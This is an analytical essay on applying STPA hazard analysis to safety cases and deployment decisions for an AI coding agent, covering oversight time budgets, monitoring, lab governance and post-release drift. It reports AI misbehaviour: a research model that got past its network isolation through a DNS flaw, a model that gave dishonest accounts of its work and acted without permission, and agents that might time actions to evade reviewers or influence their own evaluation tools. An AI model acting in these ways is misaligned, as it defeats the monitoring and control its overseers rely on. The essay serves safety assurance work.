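Bias can return when someone turns the analysis into an argument. GLS-4, about an officer who fears the consequences of stopping the agent, is embarrassing and hard to test. A writer could drop it as speculative or fold it into a general claim about staff training, and the finished argument tree would look just as complete.

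The analysis can also be biased from the start. Leveson's claim that following a prescribed process avoids confirmation bias fits a checklist better than STPA. Carlucci and colleagues say that choosing the losses, drawing the boundary, deciding who counts as a controller and grouping the scenarios are all interpretive. If analysts at a company in a hurry left a controller out of the control structure, the analysis would miss the mistakes that controller could make, and the company would have no finding to hide.

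Even an unbiased analysis can create false confidence. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. An STPA could easily have this effect because it produces a long list of unsafe control actions whether the system is safe or dangerous. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence, the list's existence scores close to zero. The company's response to the list is more informative. If the analysis led the company to hold back the agent's output until a check was complete, a reviewer can confirm that the change exists and test it. If months of analysis led to no changes, the design may already have been good, or the analysis may have been a formality.

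Even with STPA, an analysis can come too late to easily change some parts of an AI system. The company can change the agent's permissions, monitoring and approval rules fairly quickly, even after release, but what the model learned in training is much harder to change. Feakins and colleagues mention decisions that developers should weigh before training, such as whether to adopt an architecture that makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow. A company that relies on monitors reading that reasoning would need to run one STPA before choosing the architecture and another before release.

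On balance, using STPA in a safety case answers the objection about finding dangers, but the rest of the objection still applies to the choices made before and after the analysis. A reviewer can check some of those choices if the company shares the whole analysis, explains each omission from the case, and records what it changed because of the analysis. If the company shares only the finished argument, the reviewer is in much the same position as with any other safety case.

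### Whether STPA finds more than other methods

The claim that STPA finds more accident scenarios than older methods comes from Leveson and Thomas. Other researchers often repeat it, but citing the claim adds no new evidence. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites their handbook for it.

Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA by comparing the assumptions behind each method. Fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams (which map the causes and consequences of one event) are designed to find failed parts and a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The older hazard and operability study is better suited to processes with a well-defined intended behaviour than to an adversary. These are good reasons to expect STPA to find different things, but Carlucci and colleagues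 did not test this by running the other methods on the coding agent.

Comparing methods by their number of findings can mislead, because STPA produces long lists by design and the totals depend on how findings are grouped. A comparison with a fault tree, for example, could count the coding-agent analysis as about 250 scenarios or as 35 types. A controlled comparison is more convincing when separate groups of similar skill analyse the same system in the same time, and judges who do not know which method each group used count the distinct dangers. A comparison with students on a small textbook system may still reveal little about how the methods compare when experts analyse a large one.

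The best-known industrial evidence comes from Google. The claim that its two-person pilot would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, had it come earlier, was made in hindsight. A defect is easier to recognise as important after it has caused an outage, and an early warning prevents an incident only if someone acts on it.

A later account by Google engineers, published by USENIX, describes one case. Google gives each internal software service a quota of computing resources, and an automatic program reduces the quota of any service that uses much less than its share. In 2021 the program received a figure that greatly understated a critical service's usage, so it scheduled a cut. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received a warning, so the cut went ahead and caused a significant outage.

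STPA suits this kind of failure. The unsafe control action is that the program reduces a quota below what the service needs. When analysts ask how that could happen, they are led to the feedback the program relies on, which the engineers had examined less closely than the algorithm that sets quotas. Google does not date its analysis of the program, so readers cannot tell whether the engineers identified the weakness before or after the outage, but it does report finding similar problems in other systems before they caused harm. Google counts hundreds of scenarios across its analyses, and each analysis took engineer-weeks of work. It does not report how many outages came from causes its analysts had missed, and a safety case would need that figure.

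Google staff also describe STPA's coverage differently. Klein (2025) told a conference that STPA produces a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes about 50 hours spent analysing a programme, apparently at Google, that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for an hour a week. The presentation calls the result accurate but "not exhaustive". An incomplete list is still useful for finding problems to fix, but a safety case that relies on having found every unsafe control action needs something close to the comprehensive list Klein describes, which a short analysis cannot provide.

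### Whether two analysts would agree

Two competent teams analysing the coding agent separately would probably produce different safety cases. Carlucci and colleagues expect this and regard it as normal for qualitative methods, which they say are designed to make analysts' judgements open to audit, not to eliminate them. They modelled the same composite company twice, once with three controllers and once with fifteen, which gives a sense of how much analyses can differ.

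Experience at Google suggests that drawing the control structure is a major source of variation. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a two-day workshop at which seven engineers each modelled their own system. Choosing the right level of abstraction was a major challenge, and the instructors struggled to learn seven complex systems well enough to give useful feedback. Holthaus concludes that the skill takes time, practice and expert guidance. Most attendees of a later three-day workshop on the whole method did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. An AI company that gave its staff a short course and then asked them for a safety case would be relying on beginners to draw the control structure, which determines what the rest of the analysis can find.

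Differences between analysts matter more for a safety case than for design work. If a second analyst finds three dangers that the first missed, engineers can add them to the problems they need to fix, but a safety case based on the first analysis alone would be incomplete. A reviewer who sees only one analysis cannot tell how many dangers a second would add.

A company could measure this by having two teams work separately on the same system. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one team finds *a* scenarios, the other finds *b*, and *c* scenarios appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

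*a* × *b* ÷ *c*

Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 60, and the teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. But both teams will notice the obvious ones and overlook the obscure ones, so the true number missing is likely to be higher. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded scenarios are the same. A large overlap would be only mildly reassuring, but a small one would be a clear reason not to claim completeness.

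Teams could also compare the changes they recommend. If two teams conclude that the company must hold back the agent's output until a check is complete, it matters little that one recorded the problem under H-4 and the other under H-6.

### What language models add and miss

Language models can list possible hazards quickly and cheaply. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with a modified STPA of an application that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups and 145 losses those groups might suffer. From these, the model helped them find 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and merged them into 50 under human supervision. One was that the application might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would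 not have anticipated without a systematic analysis.

But the researchers then had the harder job of choosing from the long list. Fifty hazards is still several times the number Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some are not hazards in their sense. One, the lack of a central dashboard, is a missing solution. Hong and colleagues explored safeguards for three hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They did not pursue the hazard about dangerous conditions. This was reasonable in a short paper meant to illustrate the approach, but a safety case would need a rule for choosing. The model also helped the researchers find faults in their own safeguards. For example, their monitoring plan did nothing to ensure that anyone would regularly check the dashboard.

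STPA analyses drafted by language models may also contain errors. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which about half or fewer of the models' STPA outputs were correct, and another that found the results unreliable without human help. In their own tool, a person draws up the losses, hazards and control structure. GPT-4o receives these, including a picture of the control structure, and drafts 50 unsafe control actions or loss scenarios at a time. An engineer then removes the incorrect ones and adds others. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report a high degree of accuracy. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to a current model's.

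The way Raeisdanaei and colleagues measured accuracy is likely to remain a problem even with better models. They checked how many of the model's suggestions an engineer accepted and how well the model linked one item to another. Neither measure accounts for dangers the model failed to suggest. They also tested the tool on an example from the STPA handbook, which is public, so the model may have seen a worked answer in training. A harder test would give the model only the design documents written before a system's accident or outage, then check whether its drafts include what went wrong. Google's quota program would suit this test, provided the model had not read about the outage. The same test would work for human analysts who did not know the history.

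Raeisdanaei and colleagues suggest that a model could help counter engineers' confirmation bias. It might, since a model can be told to look only for faults and has no launch deadline to meet. The benefit is lost if the engineer who wants the launch also decides which suggestions to delete. The company would need to keep the deleted suggestions and the reasons for deleting them, so that a reviewer could check whether the engineer had removed inconvenient ones. The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* partly enforces such a record by requiring a reason for every combination the model skips.

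Using a language model to analyse the coding agent also reintroduces H-7, the agent's influence over the tools used to judge it. If the company drafts the loss scenarios with the agent's underlying model, or a closely related one, that model helps determine which of its own possible failures people examine. It could omit some without any intent to deceive, because it shares a blind spot with the agent. Having a second copy of the model check the first would help little, and the overlap between their lists would make the analysis look more complete than it was. A model from another developer would be a better check, though it may have been trained on much of the same material.

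## Using hazard findings to decide on deployment

A company can approve a deployment, reject it or approve it with conditions, and someone has to answer for that decision later. STPA doesn't estimate how often any failure would happen. To turn its findings into a decision, the company needs an acceptance rule that sets how much risk it will take and who can agree to take it.

Published definitions of "safe enough" leave open how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues, for example, use the term to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. A company could use hazard findings in its deployment decision by delaying the release until it has dealt with the serious ones, attaching conditions to the release, or passing the findings to people who estimate likelihoods.

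### A gate

With a gate, the company does not release a system while any scenario leading to a severe loss is unaddressed. This rule needs no probabilities, so it suits a worst-case method, and staff can easily tell when the company has broken it. Developers have already accepted something similar. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Developers have since revised their policies, including Anthropic in February 2026, so the comparison may be out of date. The conditions in those three policies also start from the dangers of the model, whereas an STPA gate could stop a release because approvals take too long.

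It is hard to decide when a scenario counts as addressed. For late warnings (GLS-11), the company could write a requirement, install a faster alert queue or run tests with planted warnings, and a team under pressure might call any of these enough. A stricter definition would accept only a measure tested against the scenario, a design change that makes the scenario impossible, or a named person's written acceptance of the remaining risk. Written acceptance lets staff bypass the gate, but without it they would probably find a less visible way to do so, such as rewording the scenario until it sounds mild.

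The company also has to define "severe" by grading the losses itself. A gate on L-6 would apply to nearly every finding in the coding-agent analysis. Losing control of a test repository for an hour is much less serious than losing control of the systems that train the next model, yet both count as L-6.

A gate can also discourage thorough analysis, because a team that finds 250 scenarios creates more work before launch than one that finds 40. The analysts should therefore not report to whoever wants the launch. Holding back a release can also be less safe than launching, because engineers may keep using an older agent with weaker monitoring.

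### Operating conditions

Constraints can also become limits on who has access, what the system may do or what people may use it for. This suits AI because there are options between full deployment and none. For example, a company worried that an agent will be stopped too late can let it write code but not change live services.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. Staff found the failures by using the model, but a hazard analysis could in principle have suggested some of the same limits earlier.

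Conditions on a deployment work only where the company can enforce them. Software can block a command every time, but a rule that an engineer must watch the session works only if the engineer does it. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can enforce almost nothing afterwards, so it cannot rely on later limits to make the release acceptable. Conditions also make a system less useful, and people will ask for exceptions.

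A deployment condition written for a specific hazard, such as a ban on changing live services, does not protect against hazards the analysts missed. Releasing the agent to 20 engineers instead of 2,000 limits the damage from those as well as from the hazards they found. The company should therefore include some broad limits like this at first, even if no STPA finding requires them.

### An input to likelihood estimates

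Mylius argues that loss scenarios would give risk assessors better inputs than unstructured methods do, even when a company deploys without a high-assurance safety case. Assessors usually break a threat into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine them. Carlucci and colleagues point to cyber misuse research by SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, which takes the steps from a public catalogue of attack techniques and draws on decades of threat intelligence to help estimate the probabilities. For loss of control, they found no established set of steps, no past catastrophes to count and no mature tests of how models tend to behave. STPA could help identify the steps, but assessors would still lack the data to estimate their probabilities.

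A company can measure how often some scenarios occur. Drills would show how often approval takes more than ten minutes, but not how often an agent might deliberately time its actions for when reviewers are busy. Estimates should therefore separate measured figures from guesses.

A clean record is only limited evidence that an agent is safe. If engineers have used the agent in 50,000 sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 50,000, at 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. At 120,000 sessions a year, that allows about seven serious incidents annually. The calculation also assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, which stops being true when the company replaces the model. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an upgrade can immediately open a gap in monitoring that was tuned to the previous model.

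Incident counts depend on who is counting. OpenAI reported that monitoring its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations over five months. In a lawsuit against the company, California's attorney general described the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two figures measure different things, and neither can include events that nobody noticed.

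Likelihood estimates are probably most useful for comparing two designs of the same system, since many of the doubtful assumptions affect both. They are a poor basis for claiming that the risk is below a fixed level. The company can do much of its assessment of the coding agent without them, because simple arithmetic shows that one of the constraints is not met.

### A time budget for the coding agent

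Constraint SC-6a requires oversight to detect a problem and intervene before harm occurs. A time budget tests this by adding up the delays. In this illustration, an agent has put a faulty change into a live service, and the change will do serious harm after 15 minutes. Staff take 30 minutes to detect the problem, 10 to decide what to do and 2 to stop the agent. The total is 42 minutes, so oversight does not meet the constraint.

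30 + 10 + 2 = 42 minutes, against a limit of 15

The constraint fails by 27 minutes. The 30-minute figure matches the review delay OpenAI reported for its coding agents in March 2026. The company has since extended its monitoring and may now review faster. The other figures are invented.

Nearly all the delay comes before the stop order, so a faster shutdown would help little. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Operators can use it without each research project building its own off switch. With the same system, the coding agent's total would fall only to just under 41 minutes.

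The example's 42-minute total also favors the company because it assumes that the harmful change comes at the very end of the interaction. OpenAI's half-hour starts when an interaction ends, and Carlucci and colleagues note that people often use Claude Mythos Preview for tasks lasting hours or a day. If an agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into a two-hour session, a review half an hour after the session ends comes 140 minutes after the change.

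| Remedy | What changes | Time needed against time available | Entry in the decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 42 against 15: fails | Not approved on these terms |
| Staff on duty can stop the agent without approval | Deciding takes 1 minute | 33 against 15: fails | Adopted, but not enough to approve the release |
| Live monitoring | Detection takes 2 minutes | 14 against 15: passes | Approved while alerts arrive within 2 minutes |
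| Live monitoring with an automatic stop | Detection takes 2 minutes and nobody has to decide | 4 against 15: passes | Approved; staff review every automatic stop |
| Hold all changes for an hour after the session ends | Harm takes at least 75 minutes | 42 against 75: passes | Approved for changes that the company can hold |
| Remove permission to change live services | Fastest remaining harm takes 4 hours | 42 against 240: passes | Approved without that permission |
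| Accept the risk | Nothing | 42 against 15: fails | A named executive accepts the risk until a set date, with reasons |

Live monitoring alone leaves one minute to spare. If each of the three stages finishes on time in 95% of cases and delays are independent, all three do so in about 86%, so up to one stop in seven could come too late. An automatic stop leaves much more time, but engineers who lose work to false alarms will push for a less sensitive monitor. Holding changes works for code waiting to enter the codebase but not for commands that have to take effect immediately.

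Removing the permission is the easiest remedy to check, but someone would have to work out which of the agent's other commands could do harm within 42 minutes, and any they missed would leave the constraint broken. The company would also lose the agent's help with urgent repairs. Accepting the risk could be reasonable if staff can easily reverse the harm, in which case the original grading of the loss was probably too severe.

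If the company chose to remove the permission, the decision record might read:

> The agent may write and test code in the company's repositories. It may not change live services, because a faulty change can do serious harm within 15 minutes and oversight takes 42 minutes (H-6, UCA-4.3a). Staff on duty may now stop the agent without approval, but this still leaves a delay of 33 minutes. The head of infrastructure objected that urgent repairs will take longer. Engineers will make those repairs themselves. The agent can regain permission to change live services once alerts reach staff within two minutes in unannounced tests. The chief safety officer approved this decision and can also withdraw the agent.

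The record includes the figures behind the decision, so if a later test shows that the harm takes only five minutes, staff can see at once that the two-minute condition is no longer enough.

### When thresholds and constraints disagree

Developers mostly tie their decisions to capability thresholds. The current numbered version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model can finish well-defined coding tasks and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model performs about as well as a human expert and can reliably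 evade detection across various evaluation methods. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

Thresholds and constraints can support different deployment decisions. Suppose the coding agent runs on a Tier 1 model and has permission to change live services. It crosses no threshold for loss of control, so that part of the framework gives little reason to delay the release. But the time budget still fails, and one careless command is enough to cause the harm, without expert skill or deceit.

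Whether the capability threshold or the hazard finding should decide deployment depends on the possible loss. If the worst outcome is a short outage, the company can treat it as an ordinary engineering risk. OpenAI's framework concerns severe harm, so its thresholds are not meant to catch such an outage. But if the agent can change the tests or monitoring tools that the company will use on later models, even a weak model could contribute to a much more serious failure. In that case, the company should refuse the permission because the constraint is broken, whatever the model's tier.

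In the opposite case, the company wants to use a Tier 3 model to look for faults in old code. The model works on a copy of the code on isolated machines without internet access, and two engineers read everything it produces before anyone uses it. The STPA finds no broken constraint. The threshold calls for strong safeguards, but the isolation and the engineers' review could count towards them, because OpenAI adapts its safeguards to how it releases a model.

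The argument for approving this use is that safeguards against public misuse matter little when only two people see the output. But the constraints depend on assumptions about what the model cannot do, and these are the assumptions most likely to fail in a very capable model. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training used a flaw in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, to get past its network isolation. It gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An STPA that assumed the isolation would hold would have missed this failure.

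A crossed threshold should therefore raise the standard of evidence for each constraint. For a Tier 1 model, a description of the isolated machines might be enough, but for Tier 3 the company should have capable models try to get out of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such tests, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the live internet or agents they should not have access to.

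A model's tier is uncertain. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Constraints help with this uncertainty because many of them apply at every tier. A cautious company would stop a release on the proposed terms if a constraint was broken or a threshold was crossed. It would respond to a broken constraint by changing permissions or speeding up oversight, and to a crossed threshold by strengthening safeguards and running harder tests.

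### How developers decide now

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, so these arrangements may change.

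The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to an acceptance rule. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm, whether its safeguards are proportionate, and a safety margin. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework gives no figure for an acceptable probability, and whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a "holistic judgment". This lets the company weigh unusual evidence, but makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular decision broke the rule.

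By November 2026, OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to external release. At each stage, the company considers whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. STPA could help most with assessing access, because it examines permissions and oversight. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, so it is unclear which ones the group must review.

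Anthropic's process is based on its Responsible Scaling Policy and risk reports on particular models. Carlucci and colleagues found that version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance, and oversight by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, the 2025 policy sent high-risk cases to the board and the trust. It also called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. An STPA could supply the list of risks for such a case.

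Anthropic's risk reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview contain material that resembles hazard findings. In both, Anthropic limited its security claims to unsophisticated insiders and attackers without state backing. In the Mythos Preview report, it also stated that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour. In an STPA, that would be a constraint without evidence, and the company would have to test the investigations, restrict the uses that depend on them or have someone accept the gap.

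Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted in the 2025 comparison, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan could include STPA results. But a weak model with excessive permissions might never reach a threshold, so its hazard findings would need another route to those bodies.

### Safety cases before further training

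OpenAI went further on training than on deployment in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes it harder to argue for the safety of AI than of aviation or nuclear power.

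In August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, during which it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The September pause after the DNS incident came about a week before the statement.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover alignment training (meant to reduce misbehaviour), containment and monitoring. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the intended review process. Another staff member writes a dissent report looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes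 effect immediately. OpenAI was still implementing these measures at the time.

The dissent report is the best place for an STPA, because its writer has to find weaknesses and the loss scenarios would provide a systematic list to start from. A reviewer could also recognise a thin report more easily by checking which scenarios the writer had not considered. A company could organise its own case around the three kinds of safeguard and still overlook problems between them, such as a monitor that works well but alerts someone who cannot stop the run.

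The guidelines also include a rule much like the time budget. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. This limits how long the company can take to respond, but not how long the monitor takes to notice a problem, which was the largest delay in the coding-agent example. OpenAI recommends live monitoring to address that delay, so a safety case could also limit detection time.

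The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Under them, a chief scientist could veto a training run but not the decision to give employees the finished model. Some hazards arise only once employees have the model, because they can give it access to code, messages and company infrastructure.

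### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day as the statement, news broke that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

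These reasons concern how the model behaves rather than how capable it is, so a rule based only on capability thresholds might have allowed the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions could be true, but they leave unclear whether a safety rule required the decision or the company judged the product to be poor.

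An STPA would have separated the two problems. The coding-agent analysis already covers acting without permission, since it includes the agent running commands outside its task. The company could limit the damage by removing outside tools, so a restricted release might be defensible. Dishonest reports are harder to contain, because engineers rely on them when deciding whether to stop the agent or accept its code, and removing tools would not correct this false feedback. On this analysis, the dishonesty is the stronger reason to withhold the model entirely, unless engineers can check its actions from independent logs.

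The test results alone may have been enough for OpenAI to reach the same decision. STPA would have been more useful for the questions that followed, such as which improvements would allow a release and whether employees could still use the model for some work. OpenAI hopes to train further versions from the same base model, so these questions still matter.

### Who could act on a finding

A hazard finding has little effect unless it reaches someone who can change the deployment. The table shows where a finding could reach such a person in each developer's published process.

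| Decision | Who has authority | Where a finding could enter | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training | Senior reviewers, each with a veto | Dissent report | Covers only reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, deployment | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Safety review before each stage | Leadership can reject the group's advice |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, with oversight by the board and the trust | Risk report | A report can disclose an untested safeguard while the model stays in use |
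| Google DeepMind | Safety and compliance councils | Response plan | Findings about models below the alert thresholds need another route |

Outside reviewers could add pressure on deployment decisions. ITPro reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Their findings could provide independent evidence for the constraints in an STPA. The reported agreements give these organisations access and let them report publicly, but do not give them a vote on release.

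The published record is clearer about who can widen a deployment than about who can narrow one, so it may not be obvious who should receive a finding that calls for fewer permissions. One remedy could be modeled on OpenAI's rule for unanswered alerts. The analysts would report each broken constraint to a named person, who would have a deadline for fixing the problem, restricting the system or accepting the risk in writing. If that person did not respond in time, the agent would automatically lose the permission involved.

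## Updating the documents after release

Under the coding agent's decision record, the company can restore a permission once alerts reach staff within two minutes. That condition, like most of the evidence in the model card and safety case, was written for one model and one set of safeguards. When the company changes either, staff must check which statements still hold. With traceability, they can follow recorded links from the changed model or safeguard to the entries that rely on it.

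This works only if staff can search the links. Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that engineers commonly keep STPA results in Word or Excel. In their software, each hazard or unsafe control action is an object in Python code that stores its links to other entries. Engineers can keep the analysis under version control and link a safety responsibility to the software component that carries it out. When someone edits that component, a script could list the related hazards, but a person would still have to judge whether the edit matters.

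### One model upgrade, followed through

If the company puts a stronger model into its coding agent without changing the monitors, permissions and review rules, SC-4a is the first assumption to fail, because nobody has shown that the safeguards match the new model.

Looking up every unsafe control action linked to H-4, the corresponding hazard, saves little work, because the full table by Carlucci and colleagues links 18 of the 22 to it. The lookup also misses two that matter here: UCA-4.1, in which oversight never stops an agent that is producing harmful output, and UCA-5.1, in which oversight fails to replace that output. A monitor tuned to the old model makes both more likely.

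Starting from the cause gives a shorter and better list of what to review. In GLS-15, automated detection misses harmful content or flags harmless content, for example because the material has changed since engineers built the detector. GLS-15 traces to UCA-4.1, UCA-5.1 and the two UCAs in which oversight intervenes against an agent that is working normally. The reviewer should also look at GLS-2, where people trust the agent because of its past performance, since that record comes from a different model.

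| Entry | Effect of the upgrade | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| SC-4a | No evidence that safeguards match the new model | Test the monitors and sandbox against it |
| UCA-4.1, 4.2, 5.1, 5.2 | Monitors may miss harm or raise more false alarms | Review these first |
| Claim that approval does not delay a stop (GLS-3) | Still supported, because the drills tested people | Keep |
| Claim that warnings arrive in time (GLS-11) | Still supported if the number of alerts is similar | Check the length of the queue |
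| Claim that staff notice serious warnings (GLS-16) | Loses support if the number of alerts rises | Repeat the test with planted warnings |
| Claim that pipelines hold output until a check (GLS-27) | Weakened, because the new model may find another route | Repeat the test with the new model |
| Card: evidence and version history | The share of stops within the limit describes the old model | Label the figure with its model and date |
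| Release decision | Harm may come sooner | Reopen and redo the time budget |

The planted warnings test whether a warning reaches staff and whether staff notice it, but not whether the monitor would raise one. After the upgrade, the monitor could therefore miss the new model's worst behaviour without this affecting any of the evidence for the late-stop branch of the safety case.

The release decision depended on oversight having a delay of only 33 minutes, while the fastest harm the agent could still do would take four hours. If the new model can work through the same permitted steps in 30 minutes, oversight would come three minutes too late, so the constraint fails and the company must reopen the decision. Until then, SC-4b requires the company to limit the model to what the existing safeguards can cover. If the company discovers the mismatch only after a loss, SC-4c requires it to halt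 the model, audit everything the model did in the meantime, and validate the safeguards before restarting it.

### Changes that nobody decides on

A company can use an upgrade to trigger a review because the upgrade has a date. Carlucci and colleagues looked for gradual changes as well as sudden ones, using FRAM, a method that studies ordinary variation in daily work. They modelled four activities: developing software with the agent, generating and running code, merging it into the codebase, and monitoring. Two background activities supply the infrastructure and set the policies. They then asked what would happen if several activities were at the lax end of the acceptable range at the same time, and found four patterns.

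In correlated drift, several safeguards weaken together because staff are responding to the same pressures, such as productivity and alert fatigue. Over months, they grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent submits more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they make a problem that gets past one safeguard more likely to get past the others.

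A model swap opens a similar gap overnight, for example when a company gives staff a new model before it has finished testing it.

Codebase saturation takes longer. The agent reads the codebase before each task and adds to it afterwards, so the tests, documentation and examples of normal code come to reflect its habits. If it tends to make a particular mistake, its tests may accept that mistake.

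In the remaining pattern, anchored review, the agent's explanation shapes what reviewers look for. Carlucci and colleagues stress that time pressure does not cause this, so giving reviewers more time would not be enough.

One STPA before release can anticipate some of this. GLS-7, for example, describes controllers who stop responding to real threats after many harmless alarms. But the analyst works from the rules in force that day, and a single later exception may not look unsafe. Only repeated measurement would show that drift had begun. Carlucci and colleagues also want developers to report the agent's output relative to reviewers' capacity and the quality of a sample of reviews. The table combines these figures with tests a company could design.

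| Pattern | Measurement | What to reopen if it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Number and age of exceptions; monitoring rules removed; code submitted per reviewer | Claims that treat several safeguards as independent |
| Model swap | Share of staged misbehaviour that monitors detect, before and after the swap | H-4, H-5 and the release decision |
| Codebase saturation | Share of tests the agent wrote; planted faults that those tests miss | H-7 and the evaluation results in the card |
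| Anchored review | Planted faults found by reviewers with the explanation, compared with reviewers who see only the code | Claims that rely on human review (H-2, H-3) |

Nobody has yet confirmed the patterns inside a company, although Anthropic has acknowledged that developers often auto-approve some code changes and simple commands. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns because one was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other was ordinary software quality management. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

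### Investigating an incident with CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is STPA's companion method for investigating past accidents. The investigator identifies the hazard and the broken constraint, then draws the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, the investigator asks what it should have done, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given the information available. The last step is to look for weaknesses that affect several controllers, such as poor communication, and recommend changes.

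CAST aims to avoid simply blaming whoever was closest to the accident. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021) describes this problem in healthcare, where preventable harm affects around 6% of patients and in-depth investigations often focus on front-line error. CAST findings tend to be about the organisation. For example, one analysis on MIT's list, of US Navy sailors' well-being during ship overhauls, found shortcomings in resources, planning, oversight and feedback, and in assumptions about sailors' resilience.

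Mylius points out that CAST and STPA use the same type of control structure, so a company with an existing STPA could begin investigating an incident quickly. The company can then use the findings to correct the STPA. If the analysts had already listed the scenario that occurred, the investigator asks why the measures against it failed, and the company withdraws the safety case claims that relied on them. If they had not listed it, the investigator works out at which step of the STPA they missed it.

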